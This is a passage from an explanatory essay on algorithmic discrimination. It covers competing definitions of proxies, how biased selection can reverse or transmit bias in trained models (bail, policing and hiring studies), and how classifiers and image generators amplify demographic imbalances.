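Her objection is strongest against a stricter rule than the one Prince and Schwarcz state. She says they require the feature's predictive power to come *only* from its link with the protected trait. Their definition says "at least in part", so a zip code could be a proxy for race even if it were also useful for other reasons. But they add that the trait must predict the outcome in a way that other data can't capture more directly. If race predicts repayment only because it is related to income and wealth,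 the bank can measure those instead, and the zip code should lose much of its predictive value. Prince and Schwarcz see this as an advantage of having more data, but it would do little to help an applicant whose low income results from discrimination.

A newer statistical proposal does without the control test. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, would presume that a classification is discriminatory if its mutual information with a protected trait passes a set threshold. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

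I(group; output) = H(group) − H(group | output)

H is uncertainty in bits. With two equal groups, uncertainty about an applicant's group is 1 bit before anyone sees the output. In the lending example, learning the applicant's score reduces it to 0.72, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The test uses the whole output, so nobody has to work out which of a hundred features is responsible. That is an advantage over existing law, but it measures how well an output reveals a person's group, not how badly it treats them. The loan officers' own decisions, with a 30-point gap, carry only 0.07 bits about the group. By this measure the model looks four times as bad as the officers, even though its gap is about a third as large.

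**Explanatory accounts.** Johnson thinks the focus on correlation is a mistake. According to York University's summary of a talk on the subject, she also rejects theories that depend on the decision-maker's intent. She holds that a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against a protected group. The feature need not correlate with the group today. Hellman once proposed a similar account, then criticized it, and now calls such accounts "historical".

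Defining a proxy by a history of discrimination works well for redlining. If discrimination in housing and employment shaped where Black families live, a zip code is a proxy for race regardless of what else it predicts. But the definition fails for the Facebook group for people with a genetic disease. They would want to meet others who have it even in a society that had never discriminated against them, so the group's link to the disease doesn't depend on the history that the definition requires.

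Hellman also doubts Johnson's method. Johnson sets out to describe what a proxy is, but she treats the feeling that a case is morally dubious as a sign that it involves one. Hellman points out that this feeling may instead reflect which features people ought to treat like the protected trait.

On **intentional accounts**, a feature becomes a proxy only if someone chooses it in order to reach the protected group. Hellman finds this view in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts considered every veteran who passed a civil service examination ahead of every non-veteran. Helen Feeney, a non-veteran, got the third-highest score on a 1973 examination, but the state ranked her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had lower scores. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, partly because the armed forces had long limited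 how many women could enlist.

The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that the legislature must have known most veterans were men. But it held that a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Foreseeable harm could support an inference of bad intent, but here the history of the law was evidence against it, and the preference also disadvantaged large numbers of men. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the state should have had to prove that sex played no part in its choice, because the impact was so lopsided and predictable.

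*Feeney* was about what the Constitution forbids governments to do, and the Court did not try to define proxies. It came closer to a definition in a 1993 case that Prince and Schwarcz cite, explaining that an employer who targets workers because of their pension status may be using it as a proxy for age if he assumes they are likely to be older.

The original redlining fits an intentional account, but neither of Hellman's cases does, because the insurer and the bank weren't trying to reach the protected group. Amazon wouldn't be at fault on this account either, because it tried to remove the bias once it knew about it. Hellman concludes that machine learning would involve almost no proxies on this account, and Swisher calls the intent test "essentially useless" for algorithms.

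| Account | Facebook support group | Unintentional redlining |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical (strict control test) | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Explanatory | Not a proxy | Proxy |
| Intentional | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

### What the word is for

Hellman does not choose among the three accounts. She argues that each describes a way people really use the word, and that the word alone can't tell us which is best. In practice, people want to know whether to treat a decision based on the neutral feature as if it were based on the protected trait. This matters a great deal in American law, which requires a much stronger justification for using race or sex directly than for using a neutral feature with unequal effects.

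For Hellman, whether to treat the two alike depends on what discrimination is. She takes two possible answers from the philosopher Lily Hu. On the reasons view, people discriminate by race only if they treat race as a reason for their actions. On the causes view, it is enough that race causes them to act differently. If a manager sincerely thinks race is irrelevant but unconsciously rates a Black applicant as less qualified because of race, he discriminates on the causes view but not on the reasons view. A model has no reasons of its own, so the reasons view allows only for proxies that a person deliberately chose, while the causes view is compatible with all three accounts.

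Whether a feature counts as a proxy also depends on why the law protects some traits and not others. Hellman argues that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to express contempt for them. She also holds the causes view, so on her account a feature is a proxy if it has a causal link to the protected trait and using it expresses similar contempt. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, therefore counts as using a proxy for sex. Zip codes in lending are a less clear case, but they plausibly count because people associate them with the history of redlining.

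Hellman's theory and the intentional account lead to different conclusions about university admissions. The Supreme Court ended the use of race in admissions in 2023, and some universities may now consider favoring applicants whose parents did not attend college, partly to admit more Black and Latino students. In July 2025 the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, issued guidance that such neutral criteria are unlawful if they function as proxies and the university intends them to help or harm people based on race. Hellman thinks this preference is not a proxy in the sense that matters, because favoring first-generation students demeans nobody as a racial preference might.

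Hellman is right that the purpose of the protection matters, but that purpose may differ from one trait to another, so one definition of a proxy may not suit them all. Prince and Schwarcz list several aims of anti-discrimination law, including spreading risk across society, undoing the effects of past discrimination, and keeping people from being afraid to do useful things. The last fits genetic information well, since people may avoid a test if they could lose their insurance because of the result. If that is why the law protects genetic information, charging members of a support group more is objectionable whether or not it insults them. For race, where repairing past discrimination matters more, zip codes look suspect even when they also track wealth.

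Hellman's theory also has trouble with the substitutes a model is likely to find after its developers remove the obvious ones. Rejecting graduates of a women's college sends a clear message, but preferring applicants who write "executed" sends hardly any, even if the model favors the word only because men use it more. As developers delete the terms people recognize, the remaining features may separate men from women just as well while expressing less and less. Fewer of these features would count as proxies on her account, though their combined effect could still support a disparate impact claim.

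Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, judge a model instead by whether using it worsens or reduces existing racial inequality. They discuss a hiring model that marks down people who live far from work. Distance may predict worse performance, and most of the people who live far away may belong to one racial group. Under their approach, an employer would ask how using the model would affect that group, and would not need to settle whether distance is "really" a proxy for race. But the employer would have to predict the model's effects on society, which may be harder than running a control test on its own data.

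## Whether biased data always produces a biased model

The phrase "bias in, bias out" sums up a common view of machine learning. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People made decisions that were biased against a group.
2. The training data come from those decisions.
3. Training makes a model fit its data as closely as possible.
4. So the model will be biased against the same group.

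St George's fits the argument well, but the second step covers two different situations. At St George's, the label was the decision itself. When a bank trains a model on repayments, the label is a later outcome, and loan officers' past decisions determine only which applicants have one, which is the selective labels problem described earlier. Biased loan officers distort who appears in the data, but not necessarily the labels, and this can push a model in the opposite direction from the officers' bias.

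### How biased searches can lower a group's predicted risk

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, worked out when this happens. Their main example is a police officer deciding which pedestrians to search for contraband, such as drugs or weapons. The officer knows each person's race and some facts that go on file, such as age, place and time of day. The officer also notices things that nobody records, such as how the person behaves. Each search has a cost, c, and finding contraband is worth 1. A biased officer gets an additional payoff, τ, from searching a Black pedestrian, and so searches people when

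chance of contraband ≥ c (white pedestrians)

chance of contraband ≥ c − τ (Black pedestrians)

If c is 0.3 and τ is 0.2, the officer searches white pedestrians who seem at least 30% likely to be carrying something, and Black pedestrians who seem at least 10% likely.

A developer then trains a model on the searches to predict who has contraband, using race and the facts on file. Rambachan and Roth's first theorem is that as τ rises, the model's predictions for Black pedestrians fall or stay the same, while those for white pedestrians don't change. They call this bias reversal.

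Officers search white people only when they look quite suspicious, so the white people in the data carry contraband more often than other white people of the same age in the same place. The data doesn't record the behavior that made them look suspicious, so a model trained on it overestimates the risk for white pedestrians in general. When officers search Black people on slight grounds, the Black people in the data are closer to a cross-section of Black pedestrians, and the model overestimates their risk by less.

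Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom carry contraband. Police search the 200 most suspicious people in group A and find 50 of the carriers. The table shows what three models would predict for group B if police searched it the same way, and then if they searched more of its members. The models' only input is a person's group, so each prediction is the average label for that group.

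| People searched in B | Carriers found | Trained on results of searches | Trained on whom police searched | Unsearched people counted as innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 500 | 80 | 16% | 50% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the first row, police treat the groups equally, and all three models rate them equally. Group A's figures stay the same when police search everyone in group B. The first model then rates B at 10% and A at 25%. The second rates B at 100% and A at 20%, because it predicts the police decision and so reproduces the bias. Rambachan and Roth's second theorem generalizes this result.

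Their third theorem covers the last column, where the developer fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that anyone the police didn't search was carrying nothing. This model rates B at 10% and A at 5%. Its figure for B is correct, but it misses the 50 carriers in group A whom police never searched, so B looks twice as risky as A. Developers of medical models sometimes make the same assumption about patients whom doctors never tested.

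The same reasoning applies when bias keeps people out of the data. Suppose a manager hires white applicants who seem good but Black applicants only if they seem outstanding, and much of what impresses the manager isn't recorded. The few Black employees will tend to do better work than white employees with the same recorded qualifications. A model trained on employees' performance will then rate Black applicants more highly than it would have if the manager had been fair. If a firm instead lowers its hiring standard for a group, a model trained on the people it hires may underrate that group.

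Bias reversal doesn't make a model fair. If police used the first model in the table and searched everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, they would search all of group A and nobody in group B, even though the groups are equally likely to carry contraband. The theorem compares a model trained on biased searches with one trained on fair searches, so it doesn't show that either model treats Black people better than white people.

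Rambachan and Roth checked the theorems against records from New York City's stop, question and frisk program, under which police made over 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They used only searches of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians, and trained a model on part of the data using all the recorded information, including the officer's stated reason for the stop. They then used its predictions to remove half of the remaining searches, as if police had never made them, with a lower threshold for searching Black pedestrians in some runs than in others. Finally, they trained new models on the resulting data but withheld the officers' reasons, which stood in for unrecorded behavior.

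As the simulated bias grew, the model trained on search results put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the models trained on the other two labels put more there. This suggests that the theorems hold in realistic data with a limited number of cases. But Rambachan and Roth created the bias themselves, so the simulation can't show how the officers' actual bias would have affected a model.

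### When the reversal fails

The most important assumption is that the recorded outcome is free of label bias. If officers in the example plant contraband on 200 of the 900 innocent people in group B, the records will list 300 carriers out of 1,000, and the model trained on search results will rate B at 30%, above A's 25%. Arrest records may have a similar problem when they are used to measure reoffending.

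The reversal also requires officers to have useful information that the model lacks. If their hunches about group A were no better than chance, the 200 people they searched would include about 20 carriers, and the model would correctly rate both groups at 10% despite the officers' bias.

Rambachan and Roth also assume that the officer judges everyone's risk equally well but applies a lower threshold to one group. They note that other kinds of discrimination could lead to different results. For example, a manager might hire the same share of each group but be worse at spotting talent in one of them. The people hired from that group would be closer to average, and a model trained on their performance would rate the group lower.

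A model that leaves out race can still show bias reversal if its other features predict race almost perfectly, so proxies don't always hurt the group they identify. If those features predict race only partly, the effect can go in either direction.

"Bias in, bias out" is therefore reliable when the label is a biased decision or measurement, but unreliable when bias affects only whose outcomes are recorded. According to Rambachan and Roth, hiring software is commonly trained on past human decisions, so the cases where the slogan holds are not rare.

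### Biased compared with whom?

A model may treat people more or less equally than the officials it would replace, whether or not it inherits bias from its data. A court deciding whether to use a model therefore needs to compare it with the court's own judges. Selective labels make the comparison difficult, because the model may recommend releasing people whom the judges jailed, and the data don't show what those people would have done if released.

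Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way around this problem for bail in New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others. The lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the records include what those people did afterward. The researchers could use an algorithm to pick the riskiest defendants among those the lenient judges released, treat them as jailed, and compare the resulting crime with that under stricter judges.

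In simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could have achieved such gains while reducing racial disparities. These estimates assume the algorithm would replace the judges' decisions entirely.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, reached a less encouraging result with a similar model. They studied 595,186 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, assigned to 268 judges. They trained the model on released defendants to predict misconduct, defined as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. Its features included the current charge and the defendant's criminal history but not race, ethnicity or sex. The model recommended release for the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, matching the judges' overall release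 rate.

The researchers wanted to know whether white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released got the same recommendation. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The estimated average risk of misconduct was about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants. They used a similar calculation to estimate how well the model's recommendations matched people's behavior in each group.

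The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points. Nearly all of this smaller gap came from defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The paper's estimates imply that the model would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among defendants who would have committed no misconduct, the gap was statistically significant only when the model released far fewer people.

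In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), the same economists applied this measure to the judges. The judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and 4.2 points of that gap remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. At the same overall release rate, the algorithm's disparity on this measure was nearly twice the judges'.

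This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that better predictions make it possible to choose a release policy that lowers both crime and racial disparity. But a model that simply ranks people by predicted risk may not produce such a policy.

The result also depends on the measure, which counts a gap as discrimination even if it comes from accurate predictions. Because the groups' average risks differ, a model with imperfect information will tend to give lower scores to members of the group with the lower average. A white and a Black defendant who would behave identically can therefore get different scores. Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared patients with the same score when they tested the hospital algorithm. Arnold and colleagues ran a version of that test and found that white defendants had lower misconduct rates than Black defendants with the same recommendation,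 so by that standard the model was harsher on white defendants. A model usually can't pass every such test at once.

In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull traced the gap to the model's features. In a model that adds up weighted features, the average difference in scores between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct is

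gap = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ

Here β is the weight on a feature, and Γ is how much that feature differs on average between Black and white defendants who pose the same risk. Suppose biased policing has made Black defendants 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than white defendants who pose the same risk. If a conviction adds 20 points to the score, this feature raises Black defendants' average score by 2 points relative to those white defendants.

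They built a model of this kind from 12 common features. It scored Black defendants 2.5 points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and nearly every feature contributed to the difference. Correcting for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants cut the model's squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. In these data, at least, selective labels harmed accuracy much more than equality, and there was little sign of the strong effect that Rambachan and Roth's theorem allows.

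Arnold and colleagues then subtracted from each feature the part that differed by race among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This removed the gap and still left the error 12.1% below the original model's. But the adjustment requires the court to use each defendant's race, which US law may treat as discrimination. It also equalizes treatment only relative to recorded misconduct, which partly reflects whom the police arrest.

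### Hiring by exploration

Changing how a model learns can also change whom it selects. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired only about a tenth of those interviewed.

The researchers trained a conventional model on applicants whom the firm interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would get and accept a job offer if interviewed. They then used it to choose among those who applied from 2018 to April 2019. They deliberately avoided training it to predict the recruiters' choices, and they didn't count people without interviews as failures. In Rambachan and Roth's terms, these are the two labels that lead a model to inherit a recruiter's bias.

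Even so, the model more than halved the share of interviews that went to Black and Hispanic applicants. Some of the conditions for bias reversal seem to have been missing. The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better at interview than those chosen by lenient ones. This suggests that recruiters weren't spotting talent that didn't show in the data. The model was also trained to predict the firm's own hiring decisions, which may have been biased.

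The team's second model started from the same predictions but gave extra credit for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

The uncertainty is greater for applicants whose features are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a 20% predicted chance with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has a 15% chance with an uncertainty of 8 points. The conventional model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model scores them at about 24 and 31 and ranks the second higher, because interviewing that person would provide more information about similar applicants. After every 100 applications, the researchers updated each model with the results of the interviews it had selected.

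| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share | Women's share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models selected people whom the firm was much more likely to hire, but they had opposite effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring model chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did, although it had no diversity target, and it did so even without race, ethnicity and sex as features. The credit it gives for uncertainty shrinks as it gains experience with a group, so these increases would last only if the applicants did well enough at interview.

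The demographic figures are fairly reliable, since the researchers knew the race and sex of most applicants. The models' hiring rates are less certain, because the firm never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li, Raymond and Bergman estimated these applicants' chances from the results of similar people the firm did interview. The missing interviews also meant that they could update the models only with results from applicants the recruiters had also chosen. "Quality" in this study means meeting the firm's own standards, whatever biases those contain. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small number of employees, though in that group their models' scores predicted success better than those of a model trained to copy the recruiters.

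Results could easily differ at another employer or website. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates on a working recruitment platform: recruiters searching the résumés themselves, automated matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the purely automated ones, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. At the firm Li, Raymond and Bergman studied, by contrast, both models chose more women than the recruiters did. The two studies used different models and measures, so both findings can be right.

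Li, Raymond and Bergman write that the ideal test would randomly assign applicants to recruiters, a conventional model or an exploring one. *Better Together* (2025) describes a narrower field experiment. The experimenters advertised four engineering jobs on LinkedIn, and 1,108 of the 4,323 applicants completed an interview with an AI system. The experimenters then randomly split those 1,108 into two groups and gave recruiters the AI's interview reports for only one group. The managers who held the later interviews didn't know which group a candidate came from. This design can isolate the effect of giving recruiters the reports, but comparing recruiters with a model would require a third group of applicants, from which the model alone chose the shortlist.

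## When a model's output is more unequal than its data

Li, Raymond and Bergman's conventional hiring model gave Black and Hispanic applicants less than half the share of interviews that recruiters did. The model learned from the results of interviews, not from recruiters' choices of whom to interview, so a test for amplification has to compare the model's disparity with the one in those results.

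The measure of amplification is therefore the gap between groups in the model's output minus the gap in the labels it learned from. If A is the group that the labels favor, then

amplification = (share of A accepted by the model − share of B accepted by the model) − (share of A with a favorable label − share of B with a favorable label)

A result of zero means the output is as unequal as the data, and a negative result means it is less unequal. Because the formula subtracts the gap in the labels, it doesn't measure the bias the model inherited from them. A model that reproduced the loan officers' 30-point gap would score zero, even though it had inherited all of their bias.

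Amplification also differs from unequal error rates. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B are creditworthy. A model accepts the 50 creditworthy applicants in A. It also accepts 30 applicants in B, of whom only 15 are creditworthy. The gap between the groups is 20 points in both the data and the output, so there is no amplification, yet the model rejects half of B's creditworthy applicants and none of A's. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found a similar pattern in COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off, but at all realistic cut-offs the score wrongly marked people as high-risk much more often in one racial group than in the other.

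The reverse can't happen. If a model wrongly accepts people at the same rate in both groups, and wrongly refuses them at the same rate too, then

gap in output = gap in labels × (1 − rate of wrong acceptances − rate of wrong refusals)

The multiplier is never more than 1, so the gap can't grow. A model can therefore amplify a disparity only if it makes errors at different rates for different groups.

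Some researchers use the term "bias amplification" in another sense. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024), for instance, analyzes differences in test error between groups and shows mathematically that these differences can be amplified even when the groups are the same size.

### The cooking pictures

The measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They trained a model to name the activity and the person's sex in photographs of people doing things. Women were the cooks in about 66% of the training pictures of cooking, and in 84% of the model's predictions of cooking for new pictures.

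The imbalance between the sexes grew by an average of 5 percentage points across 212 activities, and by 7.2 points for activities in which one sex already made up more than 70% of the people. However, fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. In a second collection of pictures, COCO, the imbalance grew by an average of 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object.

The model judged the activity and the person together. This helps when part of a picture is unclear, since someone who is cooking is likely to be holding a spatula. But it also makes "woman" a good guess when the scene looks like cooking and the person is hard to make out.

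Wang and Russakovsky found two faults in this measure. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men appear in 56% of its pictures of ovens, and the measure treats ovens as male objects. But a woman in COCO is more likely than a man to appear with an oven. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure recorded a fall in bias.

The measure also can't show which prediction went wrong. Men's share of the keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The rise came from the model guessing too often that a person pictured with a keyboard was a man, even though it found too few keyboards in pictures of men. Wang and Russakovsky proposed a replacement that separately measures how a person's group affects the predicted outcome and how the outcome affects the predicted group. For two groups and one yes-or-no outcome, their figure for the first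 effect is half the number that the formula above gives.

### How a cut-off widens a gap

In the lending example, the officers approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B. The model's scores, 0.46 for district 1 and 0.64 for district 2, reduce the gap between the groups from 30 points to 11 at this stage.

The lender still has to approve or reject each applicant. If the cut-off is 0.5, everyone in district 2 gets a loan and nobody in district 1 does. The lender then approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so the gap grows from 30 points to 60 and the impact ratio falls from 0.57 to 0.25.

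The cut-off produces decisions more unequal than the training data, but it reproduces more of the officers' individual decisions than a rule that preserves the scores' proportions. It matches their decisions for about 64% of applicants in district 2 and 54% in district 1, or 59% overall. If the lender instead held a lottery in which each applicant's chance of a loan equaled their score, the gap would be only 11 points, but the results would match the officers' decisions just 52% of the time. To get as many cases right as possible, a model has to give the more common answer every time, even where that answer is only slightly more common.

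The size of the effect depends on the cut-off. The lender would accept everyone at 0.4 and nobody at 0.7, so the gap would disappear in both cases.

Cut-offs seem to explain most of the average amplification in COCO. Wang and Russakovsky reanalyzed the predictions that Zhao's team had released and found that the model had labeled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. They moved the cut-off until the model predicted the right share of men, which reduced the measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own correction, which pushes the predicted sex ratio for each object back toward the one in the training data, had reduced it only to 0.021. Both results rely on the original measure, which has faults.

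Amplification can also vary a lot between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, even when the resulting models are equally accurate. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend reporting a margin of error. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness measure without one.

### Weak evidence about individuals

A cut-off exaggerates an imbalance in the data most when the model has little information about each person. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for how often the best possible classifier predicts the more common of two classes, assuming that the features are independent within each class and follow a bell curve. If 75% of cases belong to one class, and the two classes' averages on a feature are half a standard deviation apart, the most accurate classifier predicts the common class in about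 99% of cases. This happens because such a weak feature hardly ever outweighs the starting odds.

The definition covers how much a model over-predicts a class and doesn't involve groups. But if the model's inputs include each person's group, the formula applies to each group separately. The table shows this for the loan officers' decisions, using a model whose inputs are each applicant's group and one other feature. The first column gives the distance between approved and refused applicants on that feature.

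| Distance, in standard deviations | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 20% | 76 |
| 1 | 83% | 32% | 50 |
| 2 | 73% | 38% | 35 |
| 3 | 71% | 40% | 31 |

The model nearly reproduces the officers' 30-point gap when it has a strong feature, but relies mostly on the applicant's group when the feature is weak. With a fixed set of features, any correction for this over-prediction makes the classifier less accurate, so Leino and colleagues call it unavoidable. But a lender isn't limited to those features and could collect better information about its applicants.

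They found a second effect that a developer can remove without losing accuracy. When data are scarce, the usual training method gives weakly informative features too much weight. The error on each feature is small, but the errors add up if most of the weak features point toward the same class. The researchers showed this with invented data in which the two classes were equally common, so the best classifier would favor neither. Models trained on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples still over-predicted the class that the weak features pointed to. The effect grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the number of examples increased.

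This also happens in image models. A network trained to label celebrities as "attractive" or not predicted one of the two labels too often, and removing selected features eliminated 95% of the excess. A résumé model could have the same problem if it uses thousands of words and many are slightly more common on men's résumés.

### When the group is easier to recognize than the answer

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) ran experiments in which they controlled the bias themselves. They took standard collections of small images, randomly labeled half the categories positive and the other half negative, and trained networks to tell the two apart. They created two artificial groups by inverting some images, as in a photographic negative.

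Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, but the researchers could choose how strongly to link it to the label. In one setting they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, the same proportions as in the lending districts. They chose inversion because it is easy to detect. A network trained to detect it was right 96% of the time on CIFAR-100, the harder image collection, and every time on a collection of clothing pictures.

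The networks showed no amplification when inversion had no link to the label. When the link was partial, they consistently made the gap larger than it was in the data, and the effect generally grew with the strength of the link. The effect disappeared when the link was total, because a gap of 100 points can't widen.

The team then varied the networks and the data:

- **Capacity.** Amplification was high in the smallest networks, lower in medium-sized ones and higher again in the largest. The researchers suspect that a small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was inversion. A large one has room to learn both the object and the inversion, and uses the second to make its predictions more confident.
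- **Accuracy.** Accuracy rose steadily as the networks got deeper and wider, so the most accurate network wasn't the one that amplified least. The researchers also varied a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. The value that minimized amplification was nearly three times the value that gave the best accuracy.
- **Amount of data.** Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Networks trained on very little data also amplified less, probably because they hadn't picked up the link in the first place.
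- **Overconfidence.** A model is overconfident if, for example, fewer than 90% of its predictions are right when it gives them 90% confidence. Among larger networks, amplification and overconfidence rose together. Among small ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose, so a developer can't use one to detect the other.

Amplification also changed during training. Early on, the networks did very well on images whose label was the usual one for their group and very badly on the rest, which suggests they were relying mostly on whether an image was inverted. As training continued, they learned to recognize the objects, and amplification declined.

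To check this explanation, Hall and colleagues swapped class and group. The networks now had to classify images as inverted or not, and the object in each picture determined its group. The networks dampened the bias early in training. In another experiment, the researchers laid one picture over another, so that one determined the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The networks dampened the bias when the class picture was clearer and increasingly amplified it as the group picture became more prominent. This is the best evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers changed only the visibility and kept the link between group and label the same.

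The experiments used small images, two classes and artificial groups, so their numerical results won't apply to lending or medicine, but the same mechanism might. In a chest X-ray, for example, a patient's sex may well be easier to detect than a disease. A developer usually can't change this difference, and even measuring it may require building a model that predicts people's sex or race.

### Captions that don't match the prompts

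Some of the most striking examples of amplification involve image generators. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) argue that much of this amplification comes from a faulty comparison.

"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" examines Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written prompts and whose training data are public. For each of 62 occupations, the researchers generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training data and 10% in the output. On average across occupations, the share of women was 12.57 percentage points further from 50% in the output than in the training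 data.

People tend to mention a person's sex in a caption when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had captions that specified sex, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. Among engineers, women made up 40% of the pictures whose captions specified sex and 10% of those whose captions didn't. The test prompts didn't specify sex either, and women made up 10% of the engineers in the model's output.

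Captions and prompts also differed in other ways. A caption with the word "president" might refer to the head of a company or a business association, whereas the model usually generated images of heads of state from the prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with more similar captions and prompts.

| What the researchers compared | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Short prompts with all captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
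| Short prompts with captions that don't specify sex | 8.66 |
| Short prompts with the captions most similar to them | 6.76 |
| Short prompts with similar captions that don't specify sex | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions specify which sex to draw. For captions that don't specify a sex, it was 2.05. After both corrections, amplification was still statistically significant for two of the four short prompts, including "A portrait photo of", which had 8.72 points left. So the objection accounts for about two-thirds of the original figure for short prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues accept that part of the rest is unexplained.

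Their result is more useful for finding the cause than for judging the product. Someone who types "engineer" still gets women in only 10% of the pictures, even though women were a quarter of the engineers in the training data. Because the training captions differ from what users type, one possible remedy is to rewrite the captions to resemble users' prompts. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, still cites the original figures, a fall from 25% to 10%, as its example of amplification.

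### What is known about large models

Many recent studies compare generated images with the workforce instead of with the generators' training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) tested four versions of Stable Diffusion and found that they under-represented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points relative to US employment figures. Women are 48% of American scientists but 1 to 18% of the scientists in the pictures. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covered 75 professions and found that image generators exaggerated men's share of stereotypically male jobs but roughly matched the real figures for stereotypically female ones.

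Both studies describe their results as amplification. They show that the generated pictures are more unequal than the workforce, but the training pictures may have been just as unequal. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, warn against this use of the term for that reason. The remedy is to change the data if the inequality comes from there, or to change how people train or run the model if the model has added to it.

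The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Wang and Russakovsky had a small language model fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. They measured bias amplification of 0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to the text of Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to US labor statistics.

More recent work has found that the settings people use to run image generators can amplify bias. Stable Diffusion and similar models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. Roos and colleagues changed such settings without retraining the models. At low guidance and with few steps, the pictures were less biased than the training data, and at high guidance they were more biased. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a portrait of a lawyer, the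 share of men varied between 94.9% and 98.7% depending only on the number of steps. They hadn't measured the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so this result doesn't show whether the model amplified the imbalance.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, explain the effect of guidance. It aims for pictures with probability

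p(picture) × p(prompt given picture)ʷ

where w is the guidance scale. In a simplified example, half of all the pictures a model might draw are of men, and a picture of a man is three times as likely to be of an engineer. With w = 1, the engineers are 75% men, as in the data. With w = 2 the odds are squared, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, and 90% are men. With w = 3 the figure is 96%. Real pictures vary in many other ways, so the shift is less regular, but Kim and colleagues found that stronger guidance also pushed real models toward the majority group. Models that other researchers had already corrected for bias drifted away from their targets when users changed the setting. Earlier studies generally measured bias at a single guidance scale, so their figures may not hold at others.

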